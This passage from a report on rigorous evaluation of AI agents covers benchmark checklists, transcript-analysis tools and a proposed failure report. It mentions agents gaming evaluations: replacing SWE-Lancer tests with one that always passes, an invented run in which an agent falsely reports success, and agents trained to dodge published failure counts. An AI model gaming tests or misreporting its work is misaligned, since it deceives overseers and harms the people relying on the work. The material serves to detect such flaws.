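The most detailed checklist is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items in three parts. It comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

| Part | Items | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | 10 | Clear away all traces of earlier runs; keep the answers out of the agent's reach; show that each task can be solved |
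| Outcome validity | 20 | Accept equivalent answers; prevent success by guessing; measure the accuracy of any LLM judge |
| Reporting | 13 | Publish the data and harness; estimate the effect of known flaws; report statistical significance; compare with baselines |

Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and none met every reporting requirement. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the leaderboard also used, an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the time, because some requests were impossible and the correct response to them was to change nothing. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% by replacing the tests with one that always passed.

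These are mostly safeguards against wrong scores. A benchmark could satisfy all 13 reporting items without publishing how any run failed. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which works through the checklist for its own benchmark, goes further in one respect, using an auditing agent to inspect every trajectory for attempts to game the evaluation. People checked that agent's judgements. The paper also reports how much results vary between runs and states that it lacks a comparison with human researchers.

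A second set of requirements covers the analysis of trajectories. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend four steps:

1. Decide what the analysis should establish, such as whether the score is accurate or whether the agent did anything dangerous.
2. Make sure the records contain everything needed to judge that, including the agent's full instructions.
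3. Write definitions for the labels and compare the resulting labels with human ones, preferably on runs that played no part in writing the definitions.
4. Compare how often each label occurs in failed and successful runs, and don't claim that it caused the failures without an experiment.

They applied the steps to the same airline tasks and found errors in 25 of the 50. They scored 13 agents by the share of tasks each completed in all five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

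Nearly all of that rise comes from dividing by fewer tasks. On average, the agents passed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks five times out of five (20.8%), and 10 of the remaining 25 (40.0%). Excluding the other 25 was right if they were really faulty. But Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, so excluding a sound task by mistake would also have raised the score. They checked each task by hand to reduce this risk.

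### Tools for searching transcripts

Three tools do much of the work of searching transcripts, and all of them still depend on people to define what to look for.

| Tool | What it can do | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Docent | Let a researcher explore many transcripts interactively and find runs that match a written description | The result depends on the wording and on the judge |
| Inspect Scout | Run the same automated checks, called scanners, over a whole collection of transcripts | Keyword scanners miss unexpected wording |
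| Transect | Show events, token use, subordinate agents and labels on one timeline, with links to the original text | A tidy timeline can make uncertain labels look reliable |

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) show in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* why a keyword search is often not enough. To find agents that had refused a cybersecurity task, they used Inspect Scout to search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. They also advise reading some transcripts before building any scanner, including those of runs close to a limit and successful runs with suspiciously few steps.

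Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrated *Transect*, the newest of the three, in October 2026 on one run in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a research paper. The agent delegated work to 79 subordinate agents, which produced 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. Someone who read only the main agent's transcript would have missed most of the work. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to form hypotheses.

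Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysts can reach different findings by making different but defensible choices, such as which judge to use and how to define each label. Transect therefore stores the settings. It can also test whether renaming a category changes the labels, and run several judges to measure their agreement. Judges can agree and all be wrong, so someone still has to compare their labels with those of a human expert.

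*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of Inspect Scout scanners with cases that people had confirmed. The scanners looked for four benchmark flaws: access to the answers, broken tools, ambiguous answer formats and tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. A scanner using GPT-5.4 found 93% of the guessing cases, while one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 17% of the broken-tool cases.

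Counting a run as flagged when either model's scanner flagged it raised the share for broken tools to 78%, but the published scores imply that only about one flag in seven was correct. Some false alarms came from missing context. On CORE-Bench, for example, the scanners treated missing software packages as a fault, although installing them is part of the task. Such a scanner is useful for choosing which runs to read, but publishing its flags as a failure rate would be misleading.

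### A minimum failure report

None of the checklists above covers everything a reader needs to compare failures. The table below lists ten entries that together would do so, filled in for an invented run.

An agent has to move 240 appointments from a clinic's old online calendar to a new one. The old calendar exports times in universal time, and the clinic's local time is an hour ahead. The agent imports the times unchanged, checks that all 240 appointments have arrived, and reports success.

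| Entry | The calendar run |
|---|---|
| Final outcome | Failed: every appointment is an hour too early |
| Progress | Two of three milestones: appointments exported (step 22) and imported (step 47); times correct (not reached) |
| Stop cause | The agent's own decision at step 63, with a false report of success |
| Decisive step | Step 47, the import. With the right time zone, four of five continuations succeeded; with the original action, none did |
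| Failure labels | Wrong value (both labellers); incomplete check (one labeller). Kappa was 0.71 on 60 runs |
| Budget | 150 steps and 60 minutes of working time; the agent used 63 steps and 31 minutes |
| Harness | Version 2.3 of a browser harness with a file editor; the model's 1 October version, from its developer's own service |
| Technical errors | The calendar refused two connections; the agent tried again and both then worked |
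| Repeated runs | Five attempts at the task: two passed, two had the same time-zone error, and one exhausted its budget |
| Audit of passed runs | Reviewers read 75 of the benchmark's passed runs, chosen at random, and found 3 that should have failed (4%, with a Wilson interval of 1% to 11%) |

The progress entry alone would make this failure look like a near miss. The stop cause shows that the clinic would have believed the move was complete, and patients could have arrived at the wrong time. The repeated runs suggest that the time-zone error recurs. The budget entry rules out lack of time as the reason for this failure, but not for the failure of the run that exhausted its budget.

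If a run has no decisive step, the entry should be "none found", since forcing the labeller to choose one would make the data look more certain than they are. An evaluator who hasn't replayed the run should say that the choice of step is a judgement.

The audit of passed runs avoids the one-sided corrections of the WebArena-Lite audit and gives reviewers a chance to notice harm. Mohl and colleagues calculate that 75 runs are about enough to rule out a high error rate if reviewers find nothing wrong. If 5% of the runs were faulty and reviewers noticed 80% of the faults, the chance of finding none would be

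(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05

If the scanner detects only half the faults, the same calculation gives about 120 runs. Around 200 runs are recommended for estimating the error rate to within about five percentage points.

For the whole benchmark, the report should give the number of runs behind every percentage and the number that reached each milestone. Readers could then repeat all three calculations at the start of this section.

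### What such a report costs

Software can fill in about half of the entries for every run. The logs already contain stop causes, budgets, harness versions and most technical errors, as well as progress if the benchmark defines milestones, so there is little excuse for leaving these out. People have to assign the labels, identify the decisive step and carry out the audit, which is more realistic for a random sample of runs than for all of them.

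Reading even a sample of transcripts takes a lot of work. Mohl and colleagues wanted 100 confirmed examples of each flaw to measure a scanner's accuracy, but their five reviewers read about 1,500 transcripts and still had trouble collecting that many. If a flaw occurs in 10% of runs, someone has to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 examples.

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on more runs or on analyzing the transcripts of existing ones. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few transcripts closely is usually worth more. On cost, they argue that a judge has to read a run only a few times, while the agent rereads its own history at every step. The better choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. More runs help to separate two models with similar scores, but they would only have repeated the errors in the 25 faulty airline tasks.

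Publishing transcripts can also expose private information, because agents that work with real email or customer records copy names, addresses and account numbers into their logs. Dubois and colleagues recommend filtering out such details before the analysis. But deleting them can hide the failure, for example when an agent has sent a message to the wrong person. Replacing each name with a consistent placeholder, such as "customer 1", protects the customer and keeps the error visible.

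Transcripts of successful runs often contain the answers. Later agents may find them online, as happened on AssistantBench, or developers may unknowingly include them in training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access instead of publishing everything. Benchmark maintainers could also publish the labels and step numbers immediately and release the full transcripts only when they retire the tasks. Until then, outsiders could not check the labels, so at least one independent group should have access to the transcripts from the start.

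Developers may also train agents to avoid the published failure categories without making the agents more reliable. If a benchmark counts a loop only when an agent repeats exactly the same action, an agent can lower its count by varying the action slightly without making progress. Training can also replace one kind of failure with another, as when the web agent trained at Google DeepMind got stuck less often but submitted more wrong answers. Evaluators can make both problems easier to detect by publishing the counts for every category alongside the success rate, and by having people label a fresh sample of runs without using the published detection rules.
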